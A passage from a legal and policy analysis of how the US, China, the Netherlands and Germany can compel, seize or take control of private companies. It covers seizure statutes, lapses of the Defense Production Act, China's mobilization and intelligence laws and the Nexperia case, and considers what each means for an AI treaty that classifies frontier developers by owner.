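| Law | What must happen first | What the president can take |
|---|---|---|
| Section 18 of the Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order; no war or declared emergency is needed | Any plant, mine or other facility of that company |
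| Industrial mobilization law (10 U.S.C. 4882, formerly 2538) | War, or imminent war, and a refusal to fill an order properly | A plant that makes arms, ammunition or necessary military supplies, or could readily do so |
| Transport law (10 U.S.C. 2644) | War | All or part of a transport system |
| Ship requisition law (46 U.S.C. 56301) | A proclamation of national emergency or defence need | American-owned ships, and ships under construction in the country |
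| Section 706(c) of the Communications Act (47 U.S.C. 606) | A proclamation of war, threat of war, disaster or other national emergency, or a need to preserve neutrality | Radio stations and some other transmitting devices |
| Section 706(d) of the same act | A proclamation of war or threat of war | Facilities for communication by wire |

The transport law derives from the act that Wilson used for the railways in 1917. The ship requisition law is among the easiest to use because it requires only a proclamation, not a prior refusal by the owner.

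Section 18 has the most unusual trigger. The president must first determine that prompt delivery of certain articles or materials is in the interest of national security, and Congress must have authorised their purchase exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme. The president then orders them from a company that can produce them and tells it that the order comes under this section. If the company refuses or fails to give the order precedence, meet the deadline, or supply the right quantity and quality, the president can take immediate possession of its facilities and have a government agency run them.

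A company that tries to fill an order but misses the date can therefore lose its plant. It also cannot hold out for a better price. If the two sides cannot agree on one, the company must deliver anyway and settle the amount afterwards. Wilful failure also carries up to three years in prison and a $50,000 fine, a heavier penalty than the Defense Production Act's.

The industrial mobilization law works in much the same way but applies only when war is under way or imminent. It comes from the National Defense Act of 1916. It is now 10 U.S.C. 4882, but older writing cites it as 10 U.S.C. 2538, its number before Congress reorganized the military procurement statutes.

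Under both laws, a takeover comes after a company has refused or failed to fill an order. An AI treaty could therefore require each party to report compulsory military orders placed with frontier developers, which would give the other parties some warning before a government took over a developer. Governments would resist this requirement, because such orders can reveal military plans.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is poorly suited to taking over an American company. To use it, the president must declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Blocking freezes the property without transferring ownership. He can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or under attack,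 and then only the property of foreigners involved. The act would let him freeze a foreign investor's shares in an American AI developer, or prohibit the developer from selling its services abroad, but not put officials in charge of the company.

### Whether "plants" and "articles" cover model weights

Congress wrote the two main plant-seizure laws for steel, shells and trucks. Section 18 covers "articles or materials" and the plants, mines or other facilities that produce them. The industrial mobilization law covers "products or materials" and plants equipped for manufacturing. A frontier developer's most valuable asset is its model weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training. Most customers use the weights through a cloud service and never receive a copy.

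No court appears to have decided whether either law covers model weights. The nearest precedent is a trade case, *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015), about digital models of teeth that a company in Pakistan had sent to Texas over the internet. The commission had power over imported "articles", and a federal appeals court held by two votes to one that the word meant material things and so excluded electronic data. A developer could argue that the 1948 law uses "articles" in the same sense.

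The government could reply that a data centre is a facility in any ordinary sense. If the developer had failed to fill a valid order, section 18 would let the government take any facility it had. Officials could also order something physical, such as a server with a copy of the model installed, and a judge might well accept that such a server is an article, much as a printed book is. But section 18 applies only to goods whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces, so the government would need to show that it had money from Congress for that purchase.

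Cloud services are harder to fit into the seizure laws, because a service is neither an article nor a material. Title I of the Defense Production Act, the Act at issue in the Pentagon's threat to Anthropic in February 2026, expressly covers services, and its definition of materials includes some technical information. Because Congress included services in the law on compulsion but not in the laws on seizure, a court would have good reason to think Congress meant the seizure laws to be narrower. If so, the US government can probably compel an AI developer to do some things that it could not lawfully seize the developer for refusing to do.

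Section 706 of the Communications Act lets a president close wire communication facilities in a proclaimed war or threat of war. The act defines "wire communication" as transmission by wire or cable, together with the facilities and services incidental to it. That definition fits the cables and switches that connect a data centre to its customers well, but it fits the computers that run a model poorly, because they do the work the customer is paying for and don't merely carry messages. A president could still close the cables, which would make the data centre useless to outside customers even if nobody took possession of it.

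Even after a lawful seizure, officials might be unable to decrypt the weights, and none of these laws requires the staff to stay and help.

### Compensation

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution allows the government to take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation". Owners can usually sue only for money, and only after the taking. A standing Treasury fund pays the judgments they win, so the government can act before Congress has approved the money.

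Under American constitutional law, temporary government control of property can count as a taking even when the owners keep their title. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court considered a mine that the government had seized in 1943 to avert a strike. Its managers had kept running it, but the Court found that the government had taken the mine and owed the company for losses that government control had caused.

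A takeover can also destroy intangible assets, such as a company's relationships with its customers. During the Second World War the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the company had no other plant to serve its customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for the lost value of the customer business as well as for the use of the building and machines. A frontier developer under military control would have a similar claim if its customers moved to competitors. It might also claim compensation for its model weights, because the Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment.

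The developer's customers would be worse off. In the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire production for a year. A company called Omnia had a contract to buy some of that steel below the market price. In 1923 the Supreme Court decided that Omnia was owed nothing, because the government had taken the steel but only frustrated the contract. A hospital that lost access to a model in a takeover would probably be owed nothing either.

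Compensation makes the American government more likely to compel an AI developer to fill its orders instead of seizing the company. The government pays the price of what it buys under a rated order, while taking over a leading developer could bring claims for the value of the whole business.

### How often the Act has expired

The Defense Production Act has had an expiry date since 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has reauthorized its provisions at least 53 times, sometimes for a few months and sometimes for five or six years, and they have lapsed at least twice in the past 40 years.

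The longer lapse ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole of the Gulf War. The government still put military orders first. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush delegated the power to place orders under section 18 and the industrial mobilization law, and the Commerce Department could run its rating system on that basis. When the Act expires, the government loses its milder law and relies on older ones that also provide for seizure. A treaty partner might mistake an expiry for a limit on American power.

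The more recent lapse began on 1 October 2025. It ended when Trump signed a funding law on 12 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)* (2025). That law extended the Act only to 30 January 2026, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026.

The next extension lasted ten weeks. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft of 2 August, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), replaced "September 30, 2026" with "December 11, 2026" in the Act's expiry clause. Section 2004 of H.R. 6500, which the House cleared on 1 September, has the same wording (Congressional Record, 2026). The House vote was 370 to 48, according to *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, a notice from the trade association ASA. Trump signed the bill the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R.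 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

The administration kept using the Act during those weeks. *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026), an October summary by the law firm Akin, describes a decision that lets the Secretary of War support petroleum production and refining.

*Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that Congress had not passed a new funding law by 3 December. Senator Mike Rounds expected another stopgap lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), and the White House had reportedly suggested 31 March. A stopgap would not automatically extend the Act. The September law put agency funding and the Act's extension in separate divisions, so Congress could keep the government open and still let the Act lapse, deliberately or by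 oversight.

A lapse would end the powers in Titles I and III but not the whole Act. Section 707's protection from liability is permanent, as are the powers to arrange voluntary agreements among companies and to review foreign investment. The munitions makers could keep cooperating, for example, but the government could not use the Act to place new rated orders with them.

As with the telephones in 1918, the statutes in force at one moment are a poor guide to a government's later powers. A treaty that listed them would have been wrong about the United States for six weeks in 2025, and could be wrong again within days of 11 December 2026. A duty to report any use of compulsion would not go out of date in this way, because it would apply whichever statute the government used.

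### What H.R. 7688 would change

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act's expiring provisions to 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. At present the president can use Title I whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence. The bill would let him use it only to deal with one of three things:

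- a national emergency that the president has declared;
- a natural disaster that the president has declared under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law;
- a public health emergency that the Secretary of Health and Human Services has determined.

The Congressional Research Service concludes that these conditions could restrict the president's use of Title I. They would probably be a weak restriction on a president determined to use it. He can declare a national emergency by signing a document, and Congress can end one over his objection only with a two-thirds vote in both houses. Dozens of declared emergencies are usually in force at once, some decades old. Trump's declaration of an energy emergency, for instance, was part of the background to his five Title III decisions in April 2026. A court might insist on a real connection between the emergency and the order, but judges are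 usually reluctant to second-guess a president on national security.

The bill might have a greater effect on everyday purchasing. The Defense Department routinely uses rated orders for aircraft parts and electronics without any particular emergency. Under the bill, it would have to tie those orders to a declared emergency or give up their priority. The president would probably issue a broad declaration and renew it every year to keep the system running. Other governments would learn very little from such a declaration about whether he was about to use Title I on an AI developer.

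If the condition worked as intended, it would help an AI treaty. Declarations of national emergency are public and dated, so the other parties would know when the United States could use its main power of compulsion. A president who used Title I without declaring an emergency would also be acting against the will of Congress, the situation in which Jackson thought presidential power was weakest.

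The bill would also forbid the government to use the Act to buy shares if that left it with 15 percent or more of a company's equity, and would require it to sell any shares as soon as commercially feasible. An AI treaty with an ownership threshold of 15 percent or higher would then not reclassify any company because of share purchases under the Act. Another provision would create a subcommittee on emerging technology, which would have to consider AI among other fields.

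Nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate by 13 August 2026. Part of the reform may have had another route into law through the annual defence policy bill. An amendment text from June 2026, held by the House Rules Committee (2026) and apparently written for that bill, would transfer some of the president's powers under the Act to the director of an interagency committee. The defence bill had still not passed on 3 December. The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 with Democrats in control of both chambers, and any bill that has not become law by then must be reintroduced.

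## 2010 to 2026: China's mobilization and intelligence laws

Most American powers to take over a company depend on an event, such as a proclamation or an order that the company has refused. China has one major law of this kind, the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, whose strongest powers apply only once the state has decided to mobilize. China's intelligence and data laws always apply, so a Chinese AI developer is subject to some state powers in peacetime and would be subject to more after a mobilization. The size of that difference partly determines how an owner-based treaty would treat the developer.

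### Who declares a mobilization

Article 8 of China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law (*中华人民共和国国防动员法*, Chaozhou city government copy) sets out how a mobilization is ordered when China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. The State Council, which is China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, propose the mobilization. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese laws between the legislature's yearly sessions, then decides on a national or partial mobilization. The president issues the order, and the State Council and the Central Military Commission carry it out.

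These two bodies can also act before the Standing Committee decides. If a direct threat calls for an immediate response, they may use any necessary measures in the law and report to the committee at the same time. Officials could therefore start taking equipment before the president issued an order, and a treaty partner that waited for the order would learn of the change late.

The Standing Committee does not appear to have declared a mobilization since the law took effect in July 2010, so there is no example to compare with the text.

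### What officials can take and what companies must do

After a mobilization decision, officials may requisition civilian resources if the state's reserves cannot meet the need in time. SHINE's *Mobilization law for defense meets key test* quotes the law: "All citizens and organizations must accept the requisition of civilian resources." These resources are the facilities, equipment, premises and other materials that organizations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. Homes and household necessities are exempt.

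The draft revision of April 2026, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), keeps the procedure of the 2010 law:

1. A military unit states what it needs.
2. A government at county level or above organizes the requisition, registers the property and gives the owner a receipt.
3. If the armed forces need the property modified, the government arranges the work with them.
4. After use, the government returns the property and restores its original function.
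5. If the property is lost or beyond repair, or the requisition has caused direct economic loss, the government pays compensation.

A data centre fits this definition easily because it is a facility full of equipment. Model weights fit less well, because the definition of civilian resources does not list technology, data or software, as the draft's articles on military production do. American law has a similar gap between what the government can compel and what it can seize. The gap probably matters less in China, because officials who seized the servers would also have the weights stored on them, and a court would be unlikely to order them to delete the copy.

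Companies with mobilization tasks in military research, production or repair must also build up reserves, train specialist teams and hold rehearsals in peacetime. Once a mobilization begins, they must deliver military orders on time, and their suppliers must serve them first, much as American suppliers do under a rated order. Library of Congress (2010) noted that a National Defense Mobilization Committee could issue directives to businesses during a mobilization. The state may also take control of whole sectors, including finance, telecommunications and information networks.

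The law can also apply to employees. Men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 owe "defence service", which includes supporting military operations, and the draft waives the age limits for people with special skills. Officials could plausibly use this to make a developer's engineers keep a model running for the army. The American seizure laws put no such duty on a company's staff.

Compensation is narrower than in the United States. The National Defense Law provides "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct economic losses, according to China Daily's English text, *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020). The 2026 draft would add the same standard to the mobilization law. The word "direct" probably excludes much of what the Kimball Laundry recovered in 1949. A Chinese developer might be paid for damaged servers but not for customers it lost to a competitor while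 the army was using the servers.

Under the draft, a company that refuses or delays a requisition first gets a deadline to comply. If it misses the deadline, the government can force it to comply and may fine it. A refusal that amounts to a crime can lead to prosecution.

### The revision of 2026

The Standing Committee passed the first revision of the National Defense Mobilization Law on 28 August 2026, and it took effect on 1 October. Threats to China's "development interests" are now a ground for mobilization, according to the copy of the official text on 党建网, a Communist Party website (*《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行*, 2026). A foreign blockade of advanced chips could plausibly count as such a threat.

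The revised wording is a smaller change than the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, suggests. The institute thinks it probably lets Beijing use the law in situations short of war, according to Domino Theory's *new law prepares chinese society for wartime crisis*. But the 2010 law already required only a threat, and the National Defense Law had listed development interests as a ground for mobilization since its revision in December 2020. Thorne's (2024) testimony to a US congressional commission, *China's National Defense Mobilization System*, already described a system for "war and non-war emergencies" that reached privately owned resources.

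The new title of chapter 10 may matter more for a treaty. Chinese law distinguishes requisition (*zhengyong*), in which the state uses property and returns it, from expropriation (*zhengshou*), in which the state becomes the owner. The chapter's title mentioned only requisition in 2010 and in the draft of April 2026, but the final title mentions both. China's constitution already allowed expropriation in the public interest, but lawmakers have now placed it among the tools of mobilization. If officials expropriated a whole developer, they would nationalize it, and its status would change even under a treaty that used the word "owns".

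Article 8 of the revised law commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilization and developing mobilization forces "in emerging fields". It does not name AI, but Adevărul's *China își pune economia pe picior de război* (2026), a Romanian news report that draws on Chinese state media, lists AI and drones among the fields the law covers. The revision also adds data and software to the required reserves, according to a Kyodo report that the Thai news site RYT9 carried on the day the law took effect.

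Article 7 requires the state to set up a data service system for mobilization and to collect and use closely related data "in accordance with law". It does not specify which companies must hand over data, when, or at whose request. Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026), a briefing from a company that sells intelligence on Chinese businesses, overstates the article by treating it as authority to collect any such data from any Chinese entity. Other laws would have to supply the missing details, and some already do.

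In *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, Hoffman argues that the draft law treats Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, as a "mobilizable asset", and that companies have a continuous duty to fit into the mobilization system. The draft partly supports her argument. It obliges organizations to complete mobilization preparations in peacetime, and it requires products on an official catalogue to meet defence requirements from the design stage. But the duties to hold reserves and rehearse apply to companies that have been given mobilization tasks. It is not public whether Moonshot has any, and a developer without them has far less to do before a mobilization than a shipyard with them.

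The revision adds one restraint. Datenna reports that special measures, such as taking control of an industry, must now be necessary, reasonable and timely. A company could cite this requirement in a complaint, but the complaint probably wouldn't stop a measure that the State Council and the Central Military Commission had ordered.

### The National Intelligence Law of 2017

The National Intelligence Law applies without a mobilization order. Under Article 7, all organizations and citizens must "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law", as translated in Cory's (2026) testimony to the same congressional commission. They must also keep secret whatever they learn about that work. Article 8 requires intelligence work to follow the law, respect human rights and protect the lawful interests of individuals and organizations.

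Article 7 states a general duty, and other provisions give particular agencies the power to make demands. The most relevant ones are these.

| Provision | What officials can demand | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Law, Article 14 | "Necessary" support, assistance and cooperation | The agency must be doing intelligence work in accordance with law |
| Intelligence Law, Article 16 | Answers to questions, files and objects, and entry to restricted places | Approval and identification |
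| Intelligence Law, Article 17 | Use of vehicles, communications equipment, premises and buildings | Prompt return, payment, and compensation for losses |
| Data Security Law, Article 35 | Data | A national security or criminal investigation need, and "strict" approval procedures |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 28 of the 2016 text | Technical support and assistance from network operators | A national security or criminal investigation need |

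Article 35 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, lets state security and police bodies obtain data for national security purposes and obliges companies to cooperate. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, could use it to obtain a foreign user's chat records from a Chinese AI developer. The ministry would need approval from within the state, and the developer would have no right to a hearing before a judge.

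Article 17 allows the ministry to put its own equipment in the developer's building when necessary. This small power of requisition applies in peacetime, but it covers only the use of particular property and gives officials no authority to run the company.

The hardest request to classify is one for new work, as when the ministry might ask the developer to train a model to find flaws in foreign software. The terms "support", "assistance" and "technical support" could all be read to cover this. However, Article 12 lets intelligence agencies form cooperative relationships with organizations and commission work from them, which suggests that lawmakers expected agencies to obtain substantial new work by agreement. Article 12 would add little if Article 14 already let an agency order any task.

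The statutory penalties for not cooperating are modest. Under Article 28 of the Intelligence Law, someone who obstructs intelligence work can receive a warning or up to 15 days' detention, and a serious case can lead to prosecution. It is not clear that a polite refusal counts as obstruction. A company that refuses a data request under Article 35 of the Data Security Law faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (at most about $70,000). Article 36 of the same law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Cory puts the maximum fine for this higher, at 5 million yuan, with possible loss of the business licence. An AI treaty that required Chinese developers to show records to foreign inspectors would need to settle how this approval worked.

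In October 2025 the Standing Committee amended one of these laws, the Cybersecurity Law, with AI in mind, effective 1 January 2026. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (金, 2026) quotes the new Article 20, which commits the state to supporting research on algorithms, building up training data and computing power, and strengthening safety supervision. The article gives intelligence agencies no new power over developers.

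### The dispute over Article 7

The dispute centres on the phrase "in accordance with law". On a narrow reading, a company has to help only if another rule entitles the agency to that help. On a broad reading, the phrase means only that companies must obey lawful agencies, and Article 14 makes nearly any request lawful.

Murray Scot Tanner, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, argued soon after the law passed in 2017 that it moved Chinese security legislation from defence to offence. In a December 2020 advisory quoted by Cory, the US Department of Homeland Security warned that Chinese companies operating data centres at home or abroad were subject to laws that required "their secret cooperation" with intelligence services. The Cipher Brief's *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece, goes furthest, concluding that foreign governments should treat every Chinese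 citizen and company as a potential intelligence collector because they cannot tell which ones Beijing has approached.

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei made the best-known case for the narrow reading. In May 2018, while the US Federal Communications Commission was considering whether to ban spending federal subsidies on equipment it judged a security risk, Huawei gave it a declaration by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun. The lawyers argued that no Chinese law authorized the government to make Huawei plant back doors or eavesdropping devices in its products, and that legal safeguards such as Article 8 limited the duty to cooperate. Chinese officials took the same position, including Premier Li Keqiang, who said in March 2019 that making companies spy was inconsistent with Chinese law and that China would not do it.

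Defenders of this reading can also cite Article 11, which directs agencies to collect intelligence on foreign actors who harm China's security and interests. This makes the duty to cooperate look like a duty to help catch spies and saboteurs. But "interests" is a broad term, and Article 10 lets agencies work abroad as well as at home.

Donald Clarke, a specialist in Chinese law at George Washington University, published a reply to the Zhong Lun declaration in 2019. He objected mainly that the lawyers treated Chinese statutes as effective limits on the Chinese state. In the United States, a company can refuse an order that no statute authorizes and expect the courts to back it, as they backed the steel companies in 1952. Clarke saw no comparable protection for a company in China, where the Communist Party stands above the courts. If so, Huawei could be unable to refuse a government demand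 for a back door even if the lawyers were right that no statute authorized one.

Cory reports that Jeremy Daum, who runs the translation site China Law Translate, later found it "far from clear" that Article 7 was meant to make people take an active part in gathering information. Cory accepts that Daum may be right but thinks this changes little, because China has no independent judiciary that could restrain the state's access to company data and no rule that would reveal when such access occurs.

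Daum's interpretation of Article 7 and Clarke's description of the political system can both be right. The text gives the narrow reading reasonable support, particularly on new work, but gives companies no way to enforce it. Repealing Article 7 would therefore do very little to reduce the state's power over Chinese developers, and a treaty that relied on its wording, in either direction, would rest on weak evidence. The dispute also concerns what the state could demand, rather than what it has demanded. Huawei and TikTok have both argued that the government has never demanded this kind of help, but outsiders cannot reliably check.

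### What Beijing has required of AI companies

The clearest public case is Meta's agreement in December 2025 to buy Manus, a company that makes AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manus had started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore. On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry announced that it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on technology exports and overseas investment. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. Manus was not a frontier developer, since it built its product largely on other companies' models, but the case shows that moving to Singapore did not put the company beyond Beijing's reach.

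The state bought no shares in Manus, but its prohibition was a compulsion order that restricted who could own the company. Under a treaty that classified developers only by who owned them, a company in this position would still count as private, even though its owners could not sell it freely.

Other reports rely on people whom the newspapers did not name, and officials have not confirmed them:

- The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might reveal secrets or be detained.
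- The Information reported the next month that some employees of DeepSeek, one of China's strongest AI developers, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports.
- The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and in September that the internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips.
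- The same newspaper reported in March 2026 that authorities had barred two founders of Manus from leaving China during the review of the sale.

These reports are consistent with one another, and several concern the same few companies, but none of them can show whether a company received a binding order or a suggestion it thought unwise to ignore. The difference would matter to a tribunal applying the International Law Commission's test of state instructions, though it might matter much less to people inside the company.

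The robotics companies AgiBot and Fourier are softer cases. They released their training datasets publicly, which looks like giving away a commercial advantage. Cory cites a RAND report that attributes the releases to state pressure to build shared resources for the industry. This motive is inferred, and the companies could also have wanted outside developers to adopt their formats.

None of these measures publicly relied on Article 7, and there is no well-known case of an intelligence agency using it against an AI developer. This is weak evidence that agencies have not used it, because Article 7 requires companies to keep intelligence work secret. The public record also consists mostly of decisions by economic regulators, which have reasons to announce what they do.

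The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI labs have been deeply involved in the country's military industry, while American developers already work with the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. A government's power to direct companies is therefore a poor guide to how far it has drawn them into military work.

### Whether the state's reach is constant

Cory argues that in China the line between a private company and an instrument of the state depends on "political discretion rather than legal principle". If that is right, there is no specific date on which a Chinese developer changes from one to the other, and an owner-based rule would misclassify it from the day the treaty took effect.

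The argument is strong for data and access, because an intelligence agency can ask for both in peacetime, under laws that apply to every company, without changing a company's shareholders or public status. The argument also applies to commercial decisions such as chip purchases and the sale of the business, which regulators can influence without taking over a lab.

It is weaker for a developer's ordinary work. Chinese labs choose most of their products, compete for customers and set their own research plans. According to the Cairo Review, the state has a practical reason to leave them some freedom, because a lab under close official control could lose its best researchers and fall behind. In a mobilization, officials could take over data centres, call up engineers and put military orders first, and the revised law provides for a change of owner. Mobilization would therefore change the state's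 legal power over new work, though the "direct threat" procedure makes the date of that change less clear.

Share ownership is a poor measure of the Chinese state's control over companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The subsidiary would still count as private under a treaty with an ownership threshold of 10 or even 5 percent. A threshold low enough to include it would also include many ordinary companies in which public pension funds hold shares.

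A control test that counted the mere power to give orders would, by contrast, cover even a lab that had never received one. Counting only orders actually given would follow general international law more closely, but the test would then depend on information that Article 7 obliges companies to keep secret.

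## 2022 to 2026: European governments take control of private companies

Since 2022, authorities in Germany, Russia and the Netherlands have each taken control of companies away from foreign shareholders without buying them out, and outsiders can tell when each did so.

### The Dutch order over Nexperia

Nexperia, headquartered in Nijmegen, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech took a majority stake in December 2019. *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (Karremans, 2025), the Dutch economics minister's timeline for parliament, dates the first warnings about the company to 18 September 2025. Informants told the ministry that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was moving money and technology to a foreign company he controlled, and planned to close or shrink the European sites.

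Karremans responded with the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had invoked since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). Parliament wrote the Act for war, threat of war and related emergencies. Its present wording covers measures "in preparation for" emergencies (quoted by a member of parliament in Karremans, 2025, *Beantwoording vragen over de situatie omtrent de ingreep bij Nexperia*), so a minister can use it in peacetime.

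The original text, in Staatsblad's *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* (1952), lets a minister forbid or order changes to goods, or stop anyone from using them up. Goods include intangible things, and an order can require action outside the Netherlands. If a company disobeys, the minister can have the work done with the company's own equipment, and its staff must help. The state compensates the owner for losses.

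Such a law would be better suited to controlling an AI developer than the American seizure laws are. Karremans used it to protect Nexperia's know-how and intellectual property as well as its machines. It could plausibly cover model weights, though no Dutch court appears to have considered the question.

The minister decided in principle on 25 September and issued the order five days later. It barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for one year, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Ordinary production could continue. The minister could, for example, block a decision to close a factory or to transfer a patent to another company.

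The Dutch minister of economic affairs denied having taken control of Nexperia. In a letter to parliament of 19 November, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), he called reports that the state had done so incorrect and described its role as that of a supervisor. But Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026) reports that the government "briefly seized control". The minister could veto large changes but could not tell Nexperia what to make, so his order was a compulsion order and stopped short of temporary administration.

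The public learned of the order on 12 October, twelve days after it took effect. The ministry told parliament in a first letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), that it had kept the order secret because the matter was commercially sensitive. A public hint had appeared on 1 October, when the official gazette published the Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Aanwijzingsbesluit toezichthoudende ambtenaren Wet beschikbaarheid goederen* (2025), which appointed officials to supervise compliance with the Act but did not mention Nexperia in its title. The ministry had told the British and German governments about the order on the day it was issued, and the American and Chinese governments almost immediately. An AI treaty could require governments to give each other this kind of prompt, confidential notice.

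### The court that moved the votes

Wingtech lost its votes through a court ruling, not the minister's order. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber in Amsterdam, which hears disputes about how companies are run, to investigate mismanagement. The court provisionally suspended Zhang the next day. After a hearing, it confirmed the suspension, appointed a non-executive director with a deciding vote, and put all the shares except one under an administrator. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025) dates the ruling to 7 October, a week after the minister's order.

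The administrator was a Dutch lawyer, according to Business Reporter. The court left one share with Yuching Holding, the Wingtech company that had held all the shares, so that it could attend general meetings and see shareholder information, according to the Dutch courts' website, Rechtspraak. The court transferred the other shares for management purposes only, so Wingtech kept the economic interest in them. Even a treaty whose terms depended on who "owns" a developer would have to specify whether the owner is the registered holder or the investor who bears the gains and losses.

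The government has always described the court case as separate from its order, and the court says the order played no part in its ruling. But the state joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests. Karremans told parliament that suspending Zhang made the board more likely to cooperate with the order.

Courts are organs of the state under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles. But they routinely appoint administrators for bankrupt companies, and few people would call those companies state actors. An AI treaty would have to specify whether court administration counts as state control. If it does not count, a government could obtain much of what it wants from a developer by supporting someone else's lawsuit.

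### China's response and the order's suspension

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to China, Malaysia and the Philippines, where workers cut them into chips, package them and test them. On 4 October, four days after the Dutch order, China imposed export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. The minister points out in Kouwenhouven, Saris and Karremans (2025), *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, that the controls required a licence for each product but did not ban exports. Slow and uncertain licensing still caused shortages, and some customers had to stop production.

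The Dutch order affected foreign factories only through the head office's authority over its subsidiaries. In October the Chinese subsidiaries stopped following instructions from Nijmegen, and Tom's Hardware reported in September 2026 that Nexperia still had no control over them. The Dutch authorities changed who ran the head office, and the company split as a result. A frontier developer with data centres in several countries would face a similar risk, because each country's government could give orders to the staff there.

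Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, after 50 days, because China had begun to allow exports again and the court's measures remained in place. Nexperia still had to report any transfer of equipment or knowledge between its sites. Karremans did not withdraw the order, and in December he told parliament that the cabinet was keeping it in reserve. If an order like this changed an AI developer's status under a treaty, the parties could disagree over whether suspending the order restored the earlier status. Foreign pressure also contributed to the suspension, so a treaty partner hurt by a reclassification might well retaliate before using the treaty's procedures.

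The court's measures have lasted longer. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full investigation and upheld Zhang's suspension, according to Reuters' *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia* (2026). Wingtech sued in China in May for 8 billion yuan. A court in Dongguan then froze up to 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets until August 2029, according to Reuters' *Chinese court freezes 2.14 bln yuan of Nexperia assets in Wingtech case* (2026). Wingtech's auditor could not verify 57 percent of Wingtech's assets, most of them in Nexperia companies that Wingtech cannot access. An AI treaty that made the owner responsible for a developer's records would fail in such a case, because the owner could not see them.

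In November 2026 Nexperia claimed $2 billion in damages from Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese business (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily operations and ordered it to withdraw certain claims in China. ANP's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* reports that Wingtech intends to fight the ruling. Penalties for disobeying the ruling are capped at €300 million, and Wingtech maintains that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

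The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* describes a filing in which Wingtech calls the officials' conduct in effect an expropriation. If the officials find a buyer for a majority stake, a case that began with a veto over moving machines will have led to a change of owner without the state ever holding a share.

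### Germany's trusteeships over Gazprom Germania and Rosneft Deutschland

Germany went further than the Netherlands and gave the shareholders' votes to a government agency. Gazprom Germania, a subsidiary of the Russian state gas company, traded gas and ran some of Germany's largest gas storage sites. A few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Gazprom transferred the company to obscure new owners, who ordered its liquidation without the approval they needed from the German government. On 4 April, the economics ministry made the Federal Network Agency, which regulates energy and telecommunications, the company's trustee, effective the same day. The agency could vote all the shares and replace or instruct the managers.

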